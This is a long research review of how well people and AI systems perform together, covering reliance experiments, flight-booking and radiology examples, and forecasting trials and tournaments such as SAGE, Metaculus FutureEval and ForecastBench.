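| AI's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

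Without feedback, students couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. The AI that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference within the range of chance). With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser. Because the researchers assigned feedback at random, this is strong evidence that feedback changes how much people rely on an AI.

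But feedback also seems to have made students more likely to follow a good adviser when it was wrong, since 67% of those with feedback gave up a right answer, compared with 38% of those without. The students with feedback had just seen the AI correct two answers they had been confident in, so it was reasonable to defer to it again. Feedback had taught them how reliable the AI was in general, but not what kind of question it would get wrong. A person needs to know this to improve on a stronger AI, and can't learn it from four conversations about unrelated puzzles.

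The AI's arguments made people easier to mislead. Among students who had a conversation with the AI, 42% adopted its wrong answer in the final round, compared with 17% of those who received only a one-line message stating the answer. It can also be hard for people to learn to distrust an AI. In the students' first experiment with feedback, 61% adopted the AI's answer to the last question, about which they felt unsure, even after the AI had been wrong four times in a row.

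These experiments measure reliance but not complementarity, because the AI argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned and so had no accuracy of its own to compare with the accuracy of a person and AI together. People might also notice a chatbot's unintended mistakes more often than wrong answers it was instructed to persuade them of. To test Berger's idea fully, researchers would have to randomly vary feedback and explanations, use an AI that makes its own mistakes, and compare performance on the later cases.

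Researchers would also have to decide what participants should learn. Kovach and colleagues gave no feedback in their experiment on guessing people's ages and saw no overall learning. They propose comparing feedback on the right answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on the accuracy of both the AI and the participant.

It may also be possible to skip the lessons and tell people where the AI fails. Cabrera and colleagues did this with "behaviour descriptions", such as a note that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. These notes could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's errors on the kinds of case described and relied on it more elsewhere. The notes didn't always work, because some failures were already obvious and people couldn't correct others even after a warning. A developer also has to find the AI's weak spots first, which takes many cases with known answers.

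### Could participants have decided well?

Another objection, from Hullman, Kale and Hartline's *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), is that researchers can't call a decision flawed if even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out the best choice from the information participants were given.

In one study, people use AI advice to decide whether to book flights. In one version, participants earn 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and lose a dollar for booking a delayed one. They lose 50 cents for turning down a punctual flight and earn 80 cents for turning down a delayed one. With these payments, a participant should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%.

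Suppose the AI predicts a delay, and it correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its warning is right 80% of the time and the participant should turn the flight down. If only one flight in ten is late, the warning is right just 31% of the time and the participant should book anyway. A participant who knows how accurate the AI is, but not how common delays are, can't tell which case applies. If they ignore the warning, the researcher has no grounds for calling it under-reliance.

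Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 had a right answer to judge people against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those 10 did so in only some of their conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a different standard from the one they used to pay them. In the flight example, a participant who turns down a flight with a 40% chance of delay is responding correctly to the payments, but will usually be marked wrong if the researcher counts only correct predictions.

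The experiment with hotel reviews and birds has a related problem. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, which was its overall accuracy. But it was only 73% accurate on the cases they saw, because a third of those cases came from groups on which it did much worse. Participants who used the 90% figure to decide how much to trust the AI would have trusted it too much.

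This objection limits what we can conclude about people, but it doesn't change the measured accuracies. If people with an AI score 69% and the AI alone scores 73%, the pair did worse, whatever the participants knew. And because the AI is assigned at random, a difference between people with and without it is caused by the AI. The experiment doesn't show that people are bad at using advice, or that better-informed people would have failed in the same way. Berger and colleagues use the objection this way, to argue that the experiments use those among the possible designs that put people at a disadvantage.

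Hullman and colleagues reject the argument that real users of AI are often just as poorly informed, so a vague experiment is realistic. Travellers who book their own flights know why they need to arrive on time and how a delay would affect them. An experiment removes those goals, and if it doesn't replace them with clear ones, each participant has to guess what counts as a good decision. The resulting variation reflects their guesses and may not resemble what they would do with their own money.

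### Rare errors and missing answers

Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. A reviewer of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions mainly to catch rare but serious errors, which an average can hide. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 10 errors, all of them missed tumours. A radiologist who checks its work finds 6 of those tumours but sends 8 healthy patients for a needless second scan. Accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.8%, so the pair does not count as complementary, although most hospitals would accept the trade. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that researchers should weight errors by how much harm they do. But an experiment with 30 cases per person may not include any of the rare, serious errors.

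All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review come from laboratory or online experiments. Results at work could be better or worse, and one reason is feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and may build up years of experience with the same model, but a manager who rejects a job applicant never learns how that person would have done. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately withheld feedback because professionals often receive it late or not at all. For such work, the many experiments without feedback may be more realistic, and the promising results with feedback may be unattainable.

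Organisations that learn the correct answers to their cases can run the experiment themselves. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised tests comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, because many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work. Each organisation would test its own staff, cases and AI model, which a pooled average can't represent. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

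## Forecasting trials: giving people a machine's prediction

In a forecasting trial, nobody can look up the answers, and a language model can't have memorised them from its training data, because the events haven't happened yet. Researchers wait for the events and then score everyone against the same outcomes. Because of the wait, the machine in the trial is often out of date before the results appear.

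### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

In August 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (IARPA, 2017). The programme aimed to improve forecasts of elections, conflicts, disease outbreaks and economic indicators by combining people with machines. Earlier IARPA tournaments had produced good methods for merging a crowd's forecasts, so the new systems had to beat a strong human-only baseline.

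*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these systems, SAGE, and a trial of it that ran from April to November 2019. The trial had 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, oil prices, flu cases and battle deaths. Forecasters recruited through Mechanical Turk earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and could win prizes for accuracy. SAGE randomly assigned 547 of them to three groups.

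| Group | What forecasters saw |
|---|---|
| Data | Charts of past values and relevant news articles |
| Model | The same, plus a statistical model's forecast |
| Adjustable model | The same, plus controls for changing the model, its data or its forecast |

The model used ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its recent values and forecast errors. Only 177 of the 398 questions had charts and model forecasts, so the three groups saw much the same information on the rest.

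The programme's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 people from the same pool, who answered the questions on a different platform without charts or models. The three SAGE groups were formed at random and used the same platform, so a difference between them is good evidence about the effect of showing a model. A difference between SAGE and the control group could also come from other things SAGE did, such as training its forecasters and recommending questions to them.

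SAGE also combined everyone's forecasts on each question into one. The formula kept the most recent 40% of forecasts and gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps or wrote detailed reasons. It then added the machine's forecast. In the most accurate version, this forecast had the weight of eight average forecasters on time-series questions and four on other questions, where the models were cruder.

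Adding a machine's prediction to people's forecasts changes the merged forecast most on questions that few people have answered. Suppose the machine gives an event an 80% chance, people give it 60% on average, and the machine counts as eight average forecasters. The merged forecast is 63% if 40 average forecasters have answered and 76% if only two have.

### Taking the 10% gain apart

The best official SAGE forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, and the best from the control group had 0.3398. These scores use the doubled version of the scale, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The gap is about 10% of the control group's score, which matches the improvement over human-only systems that IARPA reports in its summary of the programme, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*.

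The 10% gain in accuracy may be only partly due to the machines. The best SAGE version used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on 1,085 people against the control group's 538. It also merged the forecasts in a better way. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores to see how much each change contributed.

| Forecasts merged | Brier score | Share of the gain so far |
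|---|---|---|
| Control group, best control method | 0.340 | 0% |
| Control group, SAGE's method for merging people | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE forecasters, same method | 0.308 | 97% |
| The same, with machine forecasts added | 0.307 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the gain came from adding the SAGE forecasters, and only 3% from adding the machine's forecasts to the formula. The machine may have contributed more than that, because 357 of the 547 SAGE forecasters could see a model's forecast on some questions and may have used it. The calculation can't separate that influence from the benefit of having twice as many people.

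Comparing the randomised groups gives a better idea of how much the machine models helped. On questions for which the team's strongest model was available, merged forecasts from people who could see a model scored 6% better than those from people who couldn't. Adding machine forecasts to the merging formula improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. Benjamin and colleagues call the machine models "key to improving accuracy", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

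They argue more convincingly that a machine can substitute for missing people. When they removed forecasters at random, the merged forecasts got worse, but less so if the formula included a machine. An agency with a fixed number of forecasters could therefore use a machine to ask more questions without losing as much accuracy.

Managing the forecasters well seems to have helped about as much as giving them a model's predictions. People who received personal recommendations about which questions to answer eventually scored about 7% better than people who saw a standard list. In a simulation, dropping persistently poor forecasters and capping the number of answers each popular question could receive improved the score of a simple average from 0.397 to 0.375 (lower is better), while using only 38% of the forecasts.

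### Who gained from seeing a model

The next table shows how individuals did, which the merged scores don't show. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted each score for the difficulty of the question, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation worse than average. A quarter of the scores in each group were better than the figure in the last column.

| Group | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
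| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

None of the SAGE groups beat the control group on mean or median score. The group that saw a model did better than the control group only among the best scores, and its lead there was slightly larger on questions with charts (−0.618 against −0.545). Benjamin and colleagues conclude that models help skilled forecasters but not average ones.

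The table alone only weakly supports that conclusion, because the last column describes the best scores rather than the scores of people identified as skilled beforehand. Scores in the model group were also more spread out than in any other group. The model group beat the data group by 0.065 at the best quarter but by only 0.012 on average, so its worst scores were probably worse. Seeing a model may have helped some people and misled others.

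Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, have better evidence about skill. They used SAGE data that included questions from 2018, and ranked forecasters by their accuracy on 126 separate questions that had no charts or models. They then estimated how much weight people gave the machine by treating each forecast as a mixture,

y = αx + (1 − α)m,

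where m is the machine's forecast, x is what the person would have said without it, and α is the weight on the person's own belief. SAGE never asked people for x, so Abeliuk and colleagues estimated it from the forecasts of people who saw only the charts.

People gave their own view an average weight (α) of 0.86, so someone who would have said 60% and saw a machine forecast of 80% would have moved to about 63%. The spread of the forecasts fits this estimate. If everyone kept 86% of their own view, the variance between people should fall to 0.86², or 74%, of what it was. It fell to 71%, from 0.073 to 0.052.

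The typical forecaster gave a machine's forecast about a sixth of the weight of one person's. This is low, given that SAGE's models were more accurate than the average human forecast in 2019, and SAGE's own formula gave a machine's forecast the weight of several people's. Abeliuk and colleagues found that only the best forecasters trusted the models when there was reason to expect them to do well. Others tended to use a model when it agreed with what they already believed, which is when its forecast was least informative.

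The adjustable model was meant to help with this, because earlier research had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can alter it. But forecasters in the 2019 trial rarely adjusted it. A half-hour course on probability and how to weigh a model against one's own knowledge worked better. People who took it did 0.56 standard deviations better than people who had only read popular articles about forecasting. The course taught both subjects together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

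There was plenty of room for complementarity, because SAGE's best model and the best merged human forecast often did well on different questions. On 153 questions that both had answered, the model was slightly less accurate, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of a question that would predict whether the model or the crowd would do better, but found no clear pattern. Towards the end of the trial they trained a program to recognise the model forecasts that would beat the crowd. It scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

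Many of the models' worst forecasts came from faulty data, for example when a source had revised its past figures. A person who noticed the fault would have had good reason to overrule the model, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But Benjamin and colleagues say that finding such faults usually took laborious checking, and someone making five forecasts for $20 has little reason to do that.

### Advice from a chatbot

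SAGE's forecasters could see a model's forecast on a chart but couldn't discuss it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people an AI assistant they could talk to instead. On 21 November 2023, they asked people recruited online to predict six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation. The final analysis covers 991 people, who each had to message the assistant at least once but could otherwise ignore it.

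Two of the three assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, without internet access. The first assistant's instructions described the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, who start from how often similar things have happened (the base rate) and then adjust for what is different this time. The second was told to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The third, given to the control group, ran on an older and much weaker model and was told not to give forecasts.

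People with the superforecasting assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the overconfident assistant had errors 28% smaller. That difference could be due to chance, so the overconfident assistant's deliberately bad instructions seemed to do no harm. The table shows how far off each assistant was when the researchers asked it directly, followed by the average errors of the people in each group, in units of the control group's spread on each question.

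| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant | Control users | Superforecasting users | Overconfident users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving in Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
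| New AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The overconfident assistant was less accurate than the superforecasting assistant on all six questions, but its users were more accurate than the other assistant's users on three of them. On the question about flights, its direct answer was 46% too high, yet its users were almost exactly right. These results show that users did not just copy the assistants' direct answers.

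The Bitcoin question distorts the overall result. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power, but some people seem to have given something like the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher among users of the overconfident assistant, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, errors fell by 41% with the superforecasting assistant and by 29% with the overconfident one, the order one would expect. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so a new trial is needed to confirm this result.

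Even then, an assistant designed to give bad advice reduced errors by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through numbers and uncertainty helped by making people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many people had little idea of the right scale. An estimate of the number of flights that is 46% too high is still useful to someone whose own guess would have been off by a factor of ten. The control group's assistant may also have made people less accurate than they would have been alone. Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely but accept that they can't rule it out, because no group worked without an assistant.

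If forecasts improved because the conversation helped people think, a better model might add little. If they improved because people used the model's numbers, a better model would produce better forecasts, and the person might not be needed. A trial could separate these explanations by giving some people only the model's number, others a conversation without any numbers, and others no assistant.

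#### Weaker forecasters and the crowd

In several other kinds of work, such as customer support and professional writing, AI has helped weaker workers most. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting, but the more and less skilled halves of their sample gained equally. This is weak evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on skill, because their measure of skill barely separated good forecasters from poor ones. It was based on three probability questions and people's guesses about how others would answer them. In the control group, the half rated more skilled did only slightly better than the other half on the main questions (0.86 against 0.92), a difference that could be due to chance.

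The trial also tested whether an assistant makes a crowd's median forecast less accurate. The median is usually accurate because some people guess too high and others too low. If everyone consults the same assistant, they may all be wrong in the same direction. The results without the Bitcoin question look like an example of this.

| Error on five questions | Control | Superforecasting | Overconfident |
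|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median of the group | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The overconfident assistant made the average person more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues call this assistant "noisy", but its direct forecasts were too high on all six questions, and taking a median doesn't remove an error that people share. With the Bitcoin question included, the order changes again and the overconfident assistant's crowd does best (0.41, against 0.52 and 0.55), so the researchers draw no firm conclusion. Still, a tool that improves individual forecasts could make the combined forecast worse.

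Far better models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended seven months before the trial. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) notes that AI has been doing better than people at forecasting geopolitical events. Schoenegger and colleagues anticipated this with a comparison to chess. By their account, a human partner made a difference between about 1994 and 2004, and computers were much stronger after that. Current assistants would probably improve the average person's forecasts by more than 24% to 28%, but that wouldn't show that the person improves on the assistant's own forecasts.

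### Choosing the comparison instead of the number

SAGE and the chatbots gave people a forecast to accept or adjust. In a method called Human Forest, people instead choose which past cases to compare with a new one, and a database supplies how often the outcome occurred in those cases. Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues (2022) applied the method to trials of treatments and vaccines during the pandemic in *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction*.

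Suppose three forecasters use a database of past trials to predict whether a vaccine will move from the second phase of testing to the third. In this invented example, the first selects all second-phase vaccine trials and finds that 120 out of 300 advanced, or 40%. The second keeps only those run by large companies and finds that 27 out of 45 advanced, or 60%. The third also requires that the vaccine target a respiratory virus and finds that 3 out of 4 advanced. Those four trials most closely resemble the new vaccine's, but they are too few to rely on. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. They have studied it since the nineteenth century, according to a summary of the project's funding on Grantome, a database of research grants. Human Forest deals with it by combining the choices of many people.

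A random forest, the machine-learning method in the paper's title, does something similar without people. It builds many decision trees that sort past cases by their features, then predicts from how often the cases most like the new one succeeded. It can identify useful features only if they mattered in the past data. A person can also reason about what has changed, for example that regulators may act faster in a pandemic than they did before.

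Schoenegger and colleagues, who summarise the research, report that forecasters using the Human Forest database were more accurate than statistical models. This is promising, but to show that the database improved people's judgment, a trial would also need to include similar forecasters who did not use it.

Human Forest makes people think about which cases are relevant before they get a number, an advantage over showing them a finished forecast that they can simply copy. It doesn't protect them from their own biases, though. A forecaster who already believes that a vaccine will succeed can try different filters until the results support that belief. Human Forest also predates the use of language models as forecasters, and a current model could choose comparison cases too.

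### Trials that also score the machine alone

Forecasting trials often lack the AI's own score on the same questions, or report it in a form that can't be compared directly with people's scores. Schoenegger and colleagues, for example, give the assistants' errors as percentages of the true value and people's errors in units of the control group's spread. The problem remains in some newer trials, such as *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), which compared teams with and without a language model and used a prediction market's price as an outside reference.

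In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) did run all three arms, but for only half of their questions. They asked whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The replications were finished but unpublished, so participants couldn't look up the results.

The forecasts came from prediction markets, in which traders buy contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. A final price of $0.70 on a $1 contract implies a 70% chance of replication. Some markets had only human traders, all researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Others had only trading programs, and the hybrid markets had both. Each program represented a past replication study and traded when a new paper resembled that study on 41 features, such as its statistical results and its authors'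 publication records. The programs were not language models. The human traders had the full text of the paper.

The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. A market that always stayed at 50% would score 0.5.

| Field | Programs alone | People alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
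| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.523 |
| Marketing | 0.430 | – | 0.490 |
| Political science | 0.480 | – | 0.386 |
| Education | 0.458 | – | 0.488 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets matched or outperformed the programs alone in most fields (four of six), but that comparison shows only that people can help a machine. The hybrid markets had lower error than both people alone and the programs alone in sociology, by a clear margin, and in economics, by a negligible 0.003. In psychology, they did much worse than people alone. Over these three fields together, people alone had the smallest average error (0.443, against 0.453 for the hybrid markets and 0.484 for the programs).

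With five findings per field, a single finding can decide a field's result. In sociology, the human market gave a 23% chance of replication to a finding that did replicate, while the hybrid market gave it 77%. On the other four findings, the two markets' errors were almost identical.

The larger problem is that the programs' forecasts were not very informative. They gave each of the 30 findings a 61% to 76% chance of replicating, but only 17 replicated. On the 15 findings with all three kinds of market, Brier scores calculated from the published prices were 0.244 for people alone, 0.258 for the hybrid markets and 0.262 for the programs. All three were close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

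An uninformative program can still make a joint forecast worse if it has enough influence. People trading alone gave one psychology finding a 17% chance of replicating, and the programs alone gave it 71%. The hybrid market ended at 57%, and the finding failed to replicate. Each program had $500 to spend in a market, so that it would never run out, and each person had $25. Chakravorti and colleagues had adjusted other settings to balance the two sides, but in this market the price finished closer to the programs' estimate.

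Most traders said afterwards that they had relied on their own beliefs about the finding, but some had followed the price movements. A rising price suggests that other researchers know something when all the traders are people, but in a hybrid market it may only show that the programs are buying. A person who buys because the price is rising may then give the programs' predictions more weight without adding any information.

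## Forecasting tournaments: what people add when AI matches the best

The trading programs in the replication markets were too uninformative to show what people add to a good machine. The best AI forecasters of 2026 are much better. Most are language models with extra software that makes them search the news, study a question from several angles and merge the results. They score about as well as the best human forecasters in the main forecasting tournaments.

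### Ten professionals against ten bots

The most direct comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus has run since 2024. Companies, students and hobbyists enter bots that forecast, for example, how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus also selects ten professional forecasters, based on their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in spring 2026, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

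Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer. It merges each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots gave an event 60%, the professionals gave it 75%, and it happened, the bots score −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for six seasons. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' probability.

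| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons. In spring 2026 they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that the teams were equal.

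Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring, although luck affects individual rankings more than the team comparison. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best bots.

The human score may reflect some help from AI. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the professionals in FutureEval did too, it compares people who have some AI help with AI alone, and the professionals' score without AI could be lower.

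### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cups

ForecastBench, the benchmark that Byun and Wilder used, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that the superforecasters were still ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

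The columnist Tim Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.097 for superforecasters and the best AI, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems answer now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally do better in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection is fair.

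Another objection is that an AI's score may not show what it could do alone. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price by August. Bots now trade in these markets too, but a price still reflects many people's judgments, so an AI that relies on it is already combining human and machine forecasts.

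In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same questions at the same time. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI winner.

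A Cup has only about fifty questions, so the results depend heavily on luck, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares them to exhibition matches. Rankings can also make a bot look better than it is, because many people answer few questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

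### Why a tie leaves the question open

Suppose a professional and a bot each have a Brier score of 0.097. If they always give the same probabilities, combining them changes nothing. If their probabilities differ, the average of the two must score better than either. For any two forecasts a and b,

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × average of (a − b)².

If the two forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average scores 0.0945. It scores 0.087 if they differ by 20 points and 0.0745 if they differ by 30. The gain at 10 points is too small to notice in most tournaments, but the gain at 30 points is more than half the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters.

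When two forecasters tie, the benefit of averaging them depends only on how much they disagree. The leaderboards don't show how much the bots and professionals disagree, because the scores would look the same if the bots had learned to reproduce the professionals' forecasts exactly, or if the professionals did better on elections and the bots on petrol prices. The spring results give weak evidence of such a difference. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

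### No published test of professionals plus bots

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether combining forecasts from professional forecasters and bots beats using either group's forecasts alone. Metaculus already has both groups' forecasts on the same questions, so it could score their average without collecting new data.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how an average of the two teams' forecasts would have scored. The margins of error show how widely the teams' probabilities differed from question to question, and they differed more in summer than in spring. If the summer comparison also used about 100 questions, the average would have scored about one point better than either team. In spring, it would have scored better than the bots but about 0.2 points worse than the professionals. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so establishing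 complementarity would take many more questions.

The closest published test used business investments. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well people and AI models predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. They and the models compared projects in pairs or ranked them. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the human forecasters, and 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining the best expert's predictions with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model achieved alone.

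This is evidence against adding a much weaker partner, as the Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues also predicts. It doesn't show what happens when people and models are equally good. People and models also saw the same project descriptions, so the people had no private information to contribute. With only 30 outcomes, the best of many models will probably look better than it is, which makes it an unusually hard benchmark to beat.

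### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If people add value by making different errors from an AI model, a second model might be a cheaper substitute, but only if its errors also differ from the first's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters.

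The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets of errors are calculated from the same outcomes, as with Byun and Wilder's figure of 0.963. If two people each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 100%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 on questions where half of the events happen.

Spiro's other figures suggest that the models differed enough for averaging to help. Their Brier scores were 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183. The published correlations and biases imply that a simple average of their forecasts would score about 0.150, better than the best single model. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, though, so averaging would have closed only a small part of the gap between the models and the crowd.

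These models are old and had no access to news, but newer work also finds both similarities and useful differences between models' forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the most accurate set of five forecasts came from four different models instead of repeating the best one.

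Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had passed to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The test compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards the answers that the models later gave, but it was also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models (p = 0.36).

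That result is weak evidence about the present. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also covered only about the first two months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three models existed. Metaculus users are also probably less likely than most people to copy an AI.

In a further analysis, the models overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics as people had before ChatGPT. This suggests that models learned some biases from human writing, although the comparison covers only five topics. If so, a model may confirm the mistakes of people who consult it.

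### When a crowd consults the same model

In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate but the crowd's median less accurate across five of the six questions combined. To see how large this effect can be, suppose 100 people estimate how many flights will take off next month. Each is typically off by 20%, in unrelated directions, so their errors mostly cancel and the average is off by 2%. An AI model is off by 10%. The table shows what happens if everyone moves halfway from their own estimate to an AI's.

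| AI advice | Typical person's error | Error of the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.0% |
| Everyone uses one model | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Half use each of two models with unrelated errors | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Half use each of two models with similar errors (correlation 0.8) | 11.2% | 4.8% |

Each person is right to consult the AI, since doing so nearly halves their error. But the crowd's error more than doubles, because the model's error now appears in every estimate. Using a second model hardly helps if it makes similar mistakes.

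The harm depends on how accurate the model is compared with the crowd. If the model were off by only 2%, the crowd's error would fall from 2% to 1.4%. People in a real crowd also already share some errors because they read the same news, so the crowd has less accuracy to lose. A forecasting platform can avoid much of the problem by collecting people's estimates before they consult an AI, then adding the model's forecast once, as SAGE's formula did. That becomes difficult when people use AI throughout their research.

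### What may remain for people

Tournaments use questions that someone has already written and that will resolve soon. People may have more to offer outside those limits, but this view rests more on opinion than evidence.

One task for people is to choose the question. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was read. The rate could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one, and whoever wants the forecast has to decide which matters. Good Judgment takes its questions from decision-makers for this reason, and criticises ForecastBench for generating many of its questions from data series. An AI could suggest better wording, but it would still need to know what the person is trying to decide.

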